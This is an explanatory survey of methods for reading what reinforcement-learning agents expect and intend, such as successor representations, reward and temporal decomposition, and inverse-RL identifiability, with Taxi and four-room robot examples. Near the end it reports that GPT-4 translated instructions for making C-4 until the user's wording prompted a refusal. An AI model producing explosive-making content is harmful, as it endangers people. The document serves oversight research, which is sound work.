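The reported values show that the agent used a discount factor of 0.9, as the supplement states, and not 1, as the main text states. Each step in Taxi gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives 20. If the taxi needs k steps before the delivery, the value with γ = 0.9 is −10 + 30 × 0.9^k. This gives exactly 7.7147 for k = 5, 11.87 for k = 3 and −2.3744 for k = 13. With γ = 1, the values would be whole numbers.

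The second-best values are less accurate. Yau and colleagues describe the first comparison as two distinct but equally good policies. An equally short route should have the same value, 7.7147, and a route one step longer would be worth 5.94, so the agent had probably not finished learning the value of going south. In the third comparison, they report that the second-best action leaves the taxi stuck in the same state. Running into a wall should delay the taxi by only one step, because it can take its best action next, so the value should be −1 + 0.9 × (−2.3744) = −3.14. The stored value is −5.204, perhaps because the agent had hardly tried this action since early in training, when it still expected worse results.

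H matches Q, so its rows for these actions must be equally out of date. Two maps may therefore differ because of how recently the agent tried each action, as well as where the actions lead. An overseer should expect a less reliable answer about why the robot didn't take the other door than about why it took the one it did.

### Errors that leave the value unchanged

Yau and colleagues checked their implementation by confirming that H·R equals Q in each environment, but this check can't detect every error. With a reward only at Goal, the robot's two possible rows for Start, (1, 0.9, 0, 8.1) and (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1), have the same value, so a programming mistake that swapped the labels of the Vase room and the Corridor would leave every value unchanged. In general, the check misses any error e in a row for which e·R = 0. With four rooms and one reward function, it tests only one combination of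 a row's four entries, so errors in the other three dimensions go undetected.

The check was weak in all three test environments. Cartpole gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, so H·R is the total of the row. A map could place the cart at the wrong end of the track throughout and still match every Q-value. In Taxi, the check covers the expected numbers of steps, deliveries and illegal pick-ups or drop-offs, but not the route. In Blackjack, it covers little more than the difference between wins and losses.

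For a table that starts at zero, the update rule offers more protection than checking H against Q. If the code is right, H counts unrewarded states in the same way as rewarded ones, so the Vase room's entry is as trustworthy as Goal's. A separate H network also trains on its unrewarded entries, but comparing it with Q can't show whether it learned them, and unrewarded side effects are what an overseer would want to ask about.

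A better check is whether each row of H equals the present visit plus γ times the row for what comes next, in every entry, including the Vase room's. Another is to compare the map with recorded visits. If the robot always goes past the vase and the map has 0 there, either the map is wrong or the agent expects something else. With a separate network, it may be hard to tell which.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

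Reward decomposition is an alternative that needs much less memory. The designer divides the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type. It then takes the action with the highest total. If the designer penalises visits to the Vase room, the door's value of 7.2 splits into 8.1 for Goal and −0.9 for the Vase room, so an overseer can see that the robot expects to go in.

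These parts represent types of reward, not places. If the Vase room had no penalty, no part would represent it. Yau and colleagues consider the two methods complementary, since one could split a value both by state and by type of reward.

Reward decomposition can also expose false expectations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack enemies and spare friends. Bars for the parts of each Q-value showed that it predicted heavy penalties for harming friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training, the agent sometimes chose targets at random and hit friends by accident, and its learning rule included these accidents in its predictions. The agent stopped choosing at random after training, but the predictions remained, which Anderson and colleagues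 call "paranoia". An overseer who took the bars as a forecast would have expected attacks on friends that the trained agent avoided whenever it had another choice.

### Agents that must choose through named outcomes

Belief maps sit beside the agent's decisions without affecting them. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, instead make the agent choose by means of its predictions. The designer picks features that people understand, such as fuel use or a safe landing. One network predicts the successor features ψ for each action, and a second network, C, turns these predictions into a Q-value:

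Q(s, a) = C(ψ(s, a))

If C is a weighted sum, this is an ordinary successor-feature agent. Lin and colleagues also allow C to be non-linear, because features whose weighted sum supports a good policy can be hard to find.

Because a non-linear C has no fixed weights that would explain a choice, Lin and colleagues average how strongly C responds to each feature as its inputs move gradually from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one. Multiplying each average by the difference in that feature between the two actions gives the feature's contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference in Q. To keep the explanation short, they find the smallest set of favourable contributions that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. If the contributions are 5, 2, 1 and −4, the 5 alone is enough.

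Training corrects some of the errors that a value check would miss, because each prediction in ψ has its own temporal-difference target and the reward adjusts only C. By contrast, the method of Chua and colleagues corrects ψ only in the direction that affects the current Q-value. If the robot had a feature for the Vase room, the prediction for that feature should become accurate even without any reward or penalty there. Lin and colleagues compared the predictions with simulations and found that the errors were small by the end of training.

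The agents did as well as standard deep Q-networks in Cartpole and a moon-landing game. In a two-lane battle game built on *StarCraft II*, an agent with 17 features won nearly all its games against the opponent it had trained with.

The explanations revealed some flaws in the agents. One Cartpole agent pushed the cart left although it was close to the left edge of the track, because the agent gave too much weight to the angle of the pole. It acted sensibly in the mirror-image situation at the right edge, so Lin and colleagues concluded that it needed more training on the left. In the battle game, the agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent after leaving its bottom base almost undefended. It had predicted that a stronger defence would save the base, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected to do in the top lane. A belief map could show both predictions but not how the agent weighed them.

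A person must name the outcomes before training, as with any hand-picked features. Lin and colleagues argue that this is worth the effort for many applications, where suitable features often exist already. A belief map has an entry for every state, so it covers more of the side effects that nobody thought of.

### Do such explanations help people?

Neither Yau and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues ran a user study. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked Yau and colleagues for evidence that their maps would be useful to anyone. The closest evidence comes from tests of related explanations.

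Anderson and colleagues divided 124 people without AI training into four groups. One saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw neither. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. People who saw reward bars described the agent's reasoning better afterwards, and the group with both explanations did clearly better than the group with neither. All eight participants who noticed the agent's "paranoia" had seen reward bars. But the explanations didn't reliably help people predict the agent's next move. In three of the 14 situations, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best, apparently because there was too much to take in.

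Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people which rewards an agent cared about most. They tested 127 people with a driving game and 159 with *Ms. Pacman*, and reward bars improved the answers for both games. The bars nearly contain the answer to this question, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, so the improvement isn't surprising. Participants still had trouble seeing small differences. When a driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, even the best-informed group identified the preference only 55% of the time.

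Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) later compared explanations on a harder question in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four *Ms. Pacman* agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

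| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The expected rewards helped people mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, people did little better than guessing.

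The videos' success is encouraging for explanations that show future states. But the videos record behaviour and contain none of the agent's own predictions, so belief maps would have to beat this much simpler method.

People were also poor judges of whether they had understood. They rated the videos and the descriptions of the next action almost equally clear, although they were right nearly twice as often with the videos. When they felt very confident in an answer based on the descriptions, they were correct only 21% of the time. Septon and colleagues similarly found that reward bars improved people's answers without making them more confident or satisfied. A belief map could therefore seem convincing and still mislead its reader.

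None of these experiments included belief maps, but the *Ms. Pacman* design would suit them. A third NeurIPS reviewer wanted to compare the maps with agents whose intentions were known in advance, and researchers can produce such agents by training them on chosen goals. To learn whether the maps help with oversight, researchers could train robots that take different routes to the same reward, then show belief maps to one group of people and videos to another, and ask both groups which robots expect to pass the vase. Some of the robots should have out-of-date expectations, because a video can't show what those robots expect.

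## Recovering when an outcome is expected and how likely it is

Even an accurate belief map is hard to interpret one entry at a time. An entry of 0.48 for a room could mean that the robot will certainly pass through it seven steps from now, that it has a 53% chance of passing through on the next step, or that it has a 5.3% chance of entering on the next step and then staying forever. With γ = 0.9, these cases give 0.9^7, 0.53 × 0.9 and 0.053 × 9, which all round to 0.48. An overseer has time to stop a robot seven steps from the vase, but probably not one that may reach it on the next step.

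The ambiguity arises because M(s, s′) is the sum of γ^t p_t over all future steps, where p_t is the probability that the agent is in s′ at step t. Many different sequences of probabilities give the same sum.

An overseer with an exact and complete table could get around this by rearranging M = (I − γT)^(−1) into T = (I − M^(−1))/γ, then using the powers of T to find the probability of every state at every step. This rarely works with learned tables. For example, the robot that always took the vase route never updated its row for the Corridor, so that row is all zeros and the matrix has no inverse.

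### Comparing several discount factors

The three futures are easy to tell apart if the agent learns M at more than one discount factor:

| Future | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain visit in seven steps | 0.008 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 53% chance of a visit on the next step | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 5.3% chance of entering on the next step and staying | 0.05 | 0.48 | 5.25 |

If the overseer knows that the agent will make at most one visit, and that it can only happen at one particular step, two discount factors are enough to find that step, t, and the probability of the visit, p. The entry is pγ^t, so dividing the entry for γ = 0.9 by the one for γ = 0.5 gives 1.8^t. For the certain visit, the ratio is about 61, so t = 7 and p = 1. The same calculation is badly wrong for the robot that might enter and stay, giving a 71% chance of a visit in 3.7 steps. The overseer can detect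 this error with the third discount factor, because such a visit would give an entry of 0.68 at γ = 0.99, whereas the actual entry is 5.25.

In general, each unknown probability requires another discount factor, and each discount factor requires another complete table. Writing γ as e^(−k) turns the sum Σ γ^t p_t into Σ e^(−kt) p_t, which is the Laplace transform of the probabilities, so inverting the transform recovers them. *A local temporal difference code for distributional reinforcement learning* (Tano, Dayan and Pouget, 2021) shows that a linear calculation can convert successor representations with several discount factors into the paper's own code for future rewards.

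The inversion is very sensitive to errors. If the agent's entry for the certain visit at γ = 0.5 is 0.01 too high, the overseer would infer an 86% chance of a visit in 5.6 steps. If the entry is 0.01 too low, it is negative and the calculation has no answer. Tano and colleagues use approximate inverses, including a trained linear decoder. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2023) avoids the blur that inversion introduces by leaving its predictions in the transformed form, but a reader can't see the times directly in that form.

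A range of discount factors also has practical appeal. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) criticizes the successor representation for imposing a single time scale when realistic environments pose problems at many scales. Brains seem to use several time scales, at least for reward. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Masset, Tano and colleagues studied dopamine neurons, which help animals learn to predict rewards. According to Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, recordings from mice in two tasks showed that some of these neurons track mainly immediate rewards and others much later ones. This is evidence that brains use several discount factors to compute values, but not that they keep several copies of M.

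### One prediction for each future step

An agent can avoid the inversion by learning a separate prediction for each step. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, let the user pick an outcome o, which can be any number between −1 and 1 that depends on a transition. The expected future outcome at step h is

O_h(s, a) = E[ o(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

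For an event, o is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, so O_h is the probability that it happens at step h. Suppose the event is being in the Vase room, and the robot chooses a door at Start by tossing a coin. Before it chooses, its predictions are 0, 0.5, 0, 0 and so on.

Multiplying each O_h by γ^h and adding the results gives the usual discounted prediction, except for the part beyond the last step H, which is at most γ^H/(1 − γ). To keep that part below 0.1, the agent needs 44 steps of predictions when γ = 0.9 and 688 when γ = 0.99.

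The agent learns these predictions through running totals. Let Q_h be the expected discounted total of the outcome over the first h steps, with Q_0 = 0. After each move from s to s′, the agent updates every total:

Q_h(s, a) ← Q_h(s, a) + η [o + γQ_{h−1}(s′, a′) − Q_h(s, a)]

Here a′ is an action drawn from the policy that the user wants explained, so the data can come from an agent that explores more widely. Each total learns from the next shorter one and never from itself. Subtracting neighbouring totals then isolates a single step:

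O_h = (Q_{h+1} − Q_h)/γ^h

Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the totals in a table converge to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. Until the totals converge, the division can magnify their errors. With γ = 0.9, errors of 0.01 in two neighbouring totals can change O_20 by 0.16. Learning the totals with γ = 1, which a finite horizon allows, avoids this magnification.

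Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method in a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each attempted move uses one unit of fuel and fails 10% of the time. When the taxi started with 10 units, the predictions showed it picking up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finishing at step 9 or 10. When it started with 9, they showed it refuelling first and picking up the passenger no earlier than about step 18. In another state, the taxi preferred a direct route on which it had roughly a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. A single Q-value would have combined that risk with the rewards for finishing early, so the risk could not have been seen separately.

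The predictions were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001 for every event, and Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable. For the probability of running out of fuel, however, the largest error averaged 0.17 across ten training runs for actions the policy chose, and 0.34 for actions it rejected. Most errors were underestimates, because the totals start at zero and each one can improve only after the shorter ones do. A user could therefore mistake a dangerous route for a safe one while its predicted risk is still too low. These results come from a small environment where the predictions were stored in a table and exact answers were available for comparison.

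### Splitting an agent's value by time

Ruggeri and colleagues say that an agent can't learn the O_h directly from exploratory data, so they use running totals. This claim seems too strong, because an agent can learn its prediction for three steps ahead from its prediction for two steps ahead in the next state. Temporal Reward Decomposition, which Towers and colleagues published in 2024, does this for rewards.

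The method replaces each Q-value with a list of the next N expected rewards, discounted, followed by one number for all later rewards. In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The lists are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down.

During training, the target for the first number is the reward the agent has just received. The target for each later number is γ times the number one place earlier in the next state's list. The target for the last number uses the sum of the final two entries, so that it includes rewards past the end of the list. Training the sum alone did not produce correct lists, since many lists have the same sum. Checking a belief map against Q has the same weakness.

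Unlike a belief map, the list is part of the agent's decision, because the agent takes the action whose list has the highest sum. The price is that an existing agent needs retraining. Towers and colleagues started from trained deep Q-networks for three Atari games and trained new networks on the old agents' stored experience, then on fresh play. For N = 25, one training run per game gave these scores:

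| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| *Ms. Pacman* | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The retrained agents had several million extra training steps, so the decomposition may not have caused the improvement. It slowed training by only about 10%, from 274 steps per second to 248, and longer lists didn't lower the scores. For very long horizons, each number in the list can cover a group of consecutive rewards, though this makes the timing less exact.

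In *Space Invaders*, an agent with N = 40 had sharp peaks in its expected reward 6 and 15 steps ahead, while its expected third and fourth rewards were spread over several steps. The expected reward at each step is also the probability of getting a reward then, because training limits each reward in that game to 0 or 1. If rewards varied in size, an expected reward of 1 could mean a certain reward of 1 or a 50% chance of a reward of 2.

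These games are small by today's standards, but they involve images and deep networks and are a much harder test than Taxi. The bigger problem for an overseer is that the list contains only rewards, so, like reward decomposition, it leaves out unrewarded events such as passing the vase. Adding a list for each event of interest would solve this with the same update, but the network would need N more outputs for every event and action. The lists also may not describe the original agent's expectations, because a retrained agent may play like the original and still expect different things. Simulation avoids this problem, but as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a simulator isn't always available.

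### Counting only the first visit

Step-by-step probabilities can still leave it unclear how likely the robot is to enter a room at all. If the robot has a 50% chance of being in the Vase room at step 3 and a 50% chance at step 4, it may be certain to visit for exactly one of those steps, or it may have a 50% chance of being there for both. The chance that it is there at either step is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second, and this difference matters for a vase that can break only once.

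Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani (2021), in *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, count only the first visit. Their representation is

F(s, s′) = E[γ^k]

where k is the step at which the agent first reaches s′, and the contribution is 0 if it never does. F(s, s′) is 1 when s and s′ are the same state. Otherwise it is γ times the average of F(s₁, s′) over the next state s₁, so the agent can learn it by temporal differences just as it learns M.

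There is a simple link between the two. Once the agent first reaches s′, the visits ahead of it are M(s′, s′), so

M(s, s′) = F(s, s′) M(s′, s′)

For the robot at Start, F for Goal is 8.1/10 = 0.81, or 0.9², because the robot arrives in two steps. An overseer with an accurate M can find F by division, which removes the effect of long stays and repeat visits. Division doesn't work for a region with several entrances, because the length of stay may depend on where the agent enters.

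F still mixes delay with probability. The certain visit in seven steps and the 53% chance of a visit on the next step both have F = 0.48. However, F is never larger than the chance of ever reaching the state.

Moskovitz and colleagues were mainly interested in reaching goals quickly. With γ = 0.9, a policy that arrives after six steps and stays has M = 5.3 and F = 0.53, while one that arrives after two steps and leaves for good has 0.81 for both. The slow policy therefore scores higher on M, and the fast one scores higher on F. The same problem with M arose in MountainCar, where a car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. Choosing policies by their successor features favoured those that slowed the car near the goal, and greatly overestimated the value of slowing down. Using features that counted only the first arrival led to nearly optimal choices.

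Because F measures discounts, it also lets an agent combine policies. If the agent follows one policy from Start to a doorway and another from the doorway to Goal, multiplying the F values for the two legs gives the discount for the whole journey. In a four-room grid, an agent that could only combine "always up", "always down", "always left" and "always right" matched a full planner after three rounds of these calculations. The proof that this method finds the shortest path covers only deterministic environments with a finite number of states.

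In the largest test, a simulated robot arm with six joints learned to reach objects faster with first-occupancy features than with successor features. For tasks like this, the designer must also choose a threshold at which each feature counts as reached. Moskovitz and colleagues say they have little understanding of how the choice of features affects performance. Other researchers have since used F to look for intermediate goals, as in *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). These results concern performance and don't test whether people can read F.

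### Averages of futures that never happen

Suppose the robot's row has equal occupancy at two exits. The robot may choose between them at random with equal probability, or it may drive onto a slippery floor that sends it either way with equal probability. T averages over the policy's choices and the environment's randomness, so M is the same in both cases. An overseer can distinguish them by looking at the row for each action. Each action leads mostly to one exit if the robot chooses, but every action has an even split if the slippery floor determines the exit.

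An average can also hide which events happen together. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at Start to choose between the Vase room and the Corridor, then passes through either a Lab with a fragile instrument or an empty Hall before reaching Goal. In one building, the Vase room leads to the Lab and the Corridor leads to the Hall. In another, the Vase room leads to the Hall and the Corridor leads to the Lab. The robot's row for Start is the same in both buildings, with 0.45 for the Vase room and 0.405 for the Lab, and the probability of being in each room at each step is also the same. But in the first building, half the runs pass both fragile objects and half pass neither, while in the second, every run passes exactly one.

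*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) introduces the distributional successor measure, which gives the probability of each set of state occupancies that a run could produce. In the paper's example, an agent in a T-shaped maze goes right half the time, left a third of the time and back a sixth of the time. The ordinary successor measure averages these outcomes into one map, while the distributional one keeps three separate maps with their probabilities.

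With a penalty of 1 in both the Vase room and the Lab, the average loss is 0.855 in either building. The separate futures show that the loss is 1.71 in half the runs in the first building and never more than 0.9 in the second. An overseer who cares about the worst cases needs this information, and can get it for a new penalty without retraining, as long as the penalty itself isn't random.

Learning whole distributions is computationally demanding. Wiltzer and colleagues train several generative networks together, each of which produces sample states from one possible future. The networks have equal weight, so the T-maze needs six of them to represent its probabilities exactly. The loss compares every predicted future with every target future. Training was much more stable when around 20% of the samples in each target came from recorded steps and the rest from the networks' own predictions.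 With γ = 0.99, that takes about 22 recorded steps per target.

The experiments used two small problems, a pendulum and a two-dimensional world where wind pushes the agent into the nearest corner. In the windy world, the method's networks learned separate futures for different corners, while networks trained independently all learned roughly the same average. The method also predicted the spread of returns for new rewards more accurately than simulations with a learned one-step model, whose errors built up over long runs. For one reward, it correctly found that one policy was better on average and another was better in the worst 40% of runs.

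The method separates the probability of a visit from its delay and length, which also affect occupancy. The certain visit in seven steps becomes a single future with an occupancy of 0.48, and the 53% chance becomes an occupancy of 0.9 in 53% of runs and 0 in the rest. Each future's occupancy still mixes delay and length of stay, so an overseer who wants to know when the robot will reach the vase would also need a method that tracks time.

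## Separating what an agent pursues from what it merely expects

An overseer could know exactly when the robot expects to reach each room, and with what probability, without knowing which rooms it is trying to reach. A successor representation counts all future visits alike, including visits to the goal, visits to rooms on the way there, side effects of the journey, and accidents such as sliding into a room on a slippery floor.

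The agent anticipates all of these outcomes, meaning that its internal quantities predict them. It pursues an outcome if its choices depend on that outcome, so that moving or removing it would change what the agent does. The difference matters because a robot that happens to pass the vase will stop passing it if someone offers a slightly shorter route, but a robot whose goal is to be near the vase won't.

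### Two robots with the same row

Suppose two robots work in the four-room building, where the doors are one-way and a robot has to keep moving until it reaches Goal. The plain robot earns 1 for each step at Goal and nothing elsewhere. The vase-seeking robot also earns 2 for a step in the Vase room. With γ = 0.9, the plain robot values both routes at 8.1 and happens to take the one past the vase. The vase-seeking robot values that route at 9.9 and the Corridor at 8.1, so it passes the vase on purpose. Because both robots take the same route, they have the same row for Start, which is 1, 0.9, 0, 8.1.

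To tell them apart, someone can build an empty lobby between Start and the Vase room, which makes the vase route one step longer. Once the robots know the new layout, they value their options like this:

| Robot | Vase route, no lobby | One lobby | Two lobbies | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 8.1 |
| Vase-seeking | 9.9 | 8.91 | 8.02 | 8.1 |

With one lobby, the plain robot switches to the Corridor, but the vase-seeking robot stays on its route until there are two. The detour a robot accepts therefore shows roughly how strongly it pursues the Vase room. A robot that accepts one lobby but not two must earn between 1 and 2.11 there. A robot that earned only 0.5 would switch with one lobby, so switching doesn't prove that a robot has no interest in the vase.

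Staying can mislead too. A robot with a fixed instruction to take the left-hand door will stay however many lobbies there are, and a robot with an out-of-date M may stay because M doesn't yet reflect the longer route. The overseer should let the robot explore the new layout first, and then keep adding lobbies. A robot would have to earn more than 65 in the Vase room to make twenty lobbies worthwhile, so one that still goes that way is probably following a habit.

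### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. One of its basic results, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, contains the successor matrix. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, a policy is optimal for a reward r exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

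(T − Pₐ) M r ≥ 0

Here T and M belong to the policy, and Pₐ is the transition matrix for taking action a in every state. Since Mr lists the values of the states, the condition means that no other action leads to a better next state on average.

For the robots at Start, we only need to compare the row for the Vase room (0, 1, 0, 9) with the row for the Corridor (0, 0, 1, 9). The Goal entries are equal, so they cancel and leave r(Vase room) ≥ r(Corridor). Someone who watches either robot go past the vase learns only this about its reward. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because all routes are then equally good.

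Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any environment. Amin and Singh compare this to measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars. Whether the robot wants to be near the vase, however, affects what it does in other buildings.

The reward is more ambiguous if it can depend on moves between states. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is 2 in the Vase room and 0 elsewhere, the plain robot gets an extra 1.8 for entering the room and loses 2 for leaving it one step later. The loss is worth 1.8 after discounting, so the two cancel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the reward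 changes that can't be detected from different kinds of data, and notes that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Observing the robot in any number of lobbies therefore wouldn't reveal the shaping, at least while the discount factor stays the same. An overseer who inferred the shaped reward might see the bonus for entering and wrongly conclude that the robot wants to visit the vase.

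An agent that sometimes takes worse actions reveals more, because the probabilities show how much better it considers one action than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that get a bonus for acting randomly and so give every action some probability. They prove that the policy still does not determine the reward, because each choice reflects both the immediate reward and the value of everything that follows. For any such policy and any value function, exactly one reward produces both. With four rooms and two actions in each, the reward consists of eight numbers and the policy supplies only four independent probabilities, so four numbers remain free.

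*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this problem affects every estimation method, since two rewards that produce the same behaviour also produce the same data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards for events that never happen under the agent's policy also remain unknown.

### What other environments add

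Amin and Singh give an example much like the two robots. An agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x, and some of these paths pass through a square y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y. By moving the walls, the experimenter can find out that y is rewarding, and that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

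They also show how quickly an experimenter with complete control over the environment could learn all the rewards. The experimenter offers the agent choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and those odds give the state's reward. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

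Real experimenters have less control. In a simulation, Amin and Singh could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best reward estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

Cao and colleagues prove that two agents that act partly at random and have the same reward are enough to determine that reward up to a constant, if their discount factors or environments differ enough. The shaped reward shows why a different discount factor helps. At γ = 0.5, the robot still gets 1.8 for entering the Vase room, but the later loss of 2 is discounted to 1, so it now gains 0.8 by passing the vase. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for when two or three agents are enough. An overseer usually can't change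 an existing agent's discount factor, so they will have to change the environment instead.

Some changes to the environment, such as adding a lobby to both routes, would leave the two robots as hard to distinguish as before. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid also works in the second, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first. For rewards that depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger result that a reward that fits the old data perfectly could have almost any consequences wherever the new environment responds differently to an action. Testing an agent under the conditions that matter is therefore safer than inferring its reward elsewhere and extrapolating.

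*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) points out that an agent's beliefs can be just as ambiguous as its reward. A plain robot that wrongly believes the Corridor is blocked would also accept the lobby. Successor predictions can help here because the row for the Corridor door shows whether the robot expects to reach Goal that way.

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if everything is observable, the observer can design new environments, and the agent both maximises its utility and generalises to those environments perfectly. Trained networks are unlikely to do either perfectly, so a failed test may only mean that the agent got confused.

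### Weighting visits by reward

An overseer who can read the agent's rewards directly doesn't have to infer them. Multiplying each expected visit by the reward for it, M(s, s′)r(s′), gives the reward-weighted occupancy, which is what each state contributes to the value. For the two robots at Start, the contributions are:

| Room | Expected visits | Plain robot | Vase-seeking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
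| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase room | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Total | 10 | 8.1 | 9.9 |

In an online forum, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled proposed that agents should learn something like this directly, as a "Hope function". For each state and action, the function would give the states the agent expects to visit, weighted by the rewards it expects there. The agent could learn it with the same kind of recursion as Q-values. The weighting mattered to tailcalled because it emphasises what the agent can achieve over what might just happen.

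Another participant objected to building such structures by hand. They argued that a large model that learns many tasks, with the agent and its reward described in the prompt, will develop whatever is useful about successor representations on its own. tailcalled agreed that the representation should be learned, but replied that someone still has to define the feedback for training. The participant may well be right about performance, but a structure that emerges inside a network is unlabeled, so an overseer would first have to find it.

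The weights need careful interpretation, because adding 1 to the reward in every room raises the Vase room's contribution from 0 to 0.9 without changing how the plain robot behaves. Comparing the two doors helps, because the Corridor would contribute the same 0.9 on the other route.

It also matters whose reward the overseer uses. A successor-feature agent has its own reward weights w, and an FB policy has an implied reward computable from z. But many agents learn by policy gradients, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to more reward. After training, such a policy doesn't need an estimate of the reward and may not contain one. The overseer could use the designer's reward instead, but this assumes that the agent pursues what the designer rewarded, which may be what the overseer wants to check.

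Finally, a stepping stone can have a weight of zero. Suppose the Corridor is a dead end, so the plain robot has to go through the Vase room to reach Goal. The robot steers towards the Vase room even though that room still contributes nothing to the value. If the Vase room were the dead end instead, the robot would steer towards the Corridor.

### Intended and foreseen outcomes

A definition of intention should cover such means as well as final goals. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were the outcome guaranteed under that action too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. But he would still start the fire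 if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

An agent may need several outcomes together to justify an action, so the full definition looks for the smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that makes the alternative as good. The vase-seeking robot intends to visit the Vase room, because the Corridor would also be worth 9.9 if the visit were guaranteed. For the plain robot, both routes are equally good already, so the smallest set is empty. The definition separates cases that look the same in M:

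| Outcome | Expected number | Reward-weighted | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain robot visits the Vase room, routes equal | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| Vase-seeking robot visits the Vase room | 0.9 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Plain robot visits the Vase room, Corridor a dead end | 0.9 | 0 | Yes, as a means |
| Plain robot breaks the vase while passing, Corridor a dead end | 0.9 | 0 | No |

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy once the outcome is fixed and never switches policy without gaining something. With a neural network, researchers can also try altering the activations that represent the outcome.

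They apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with the video game *CoinRun*. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent kept running to the end of the level, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin. In an ordinary level, both agents would have been right to predict that they would reach the coin. Weighting those predictions by the designer's reward would have made the coin look like the goal of both.

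The test can go wrong if fixing the outcome also changes something else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A lobby is less likely to have such side effects, although a robot might like or dislike the lobby itself.

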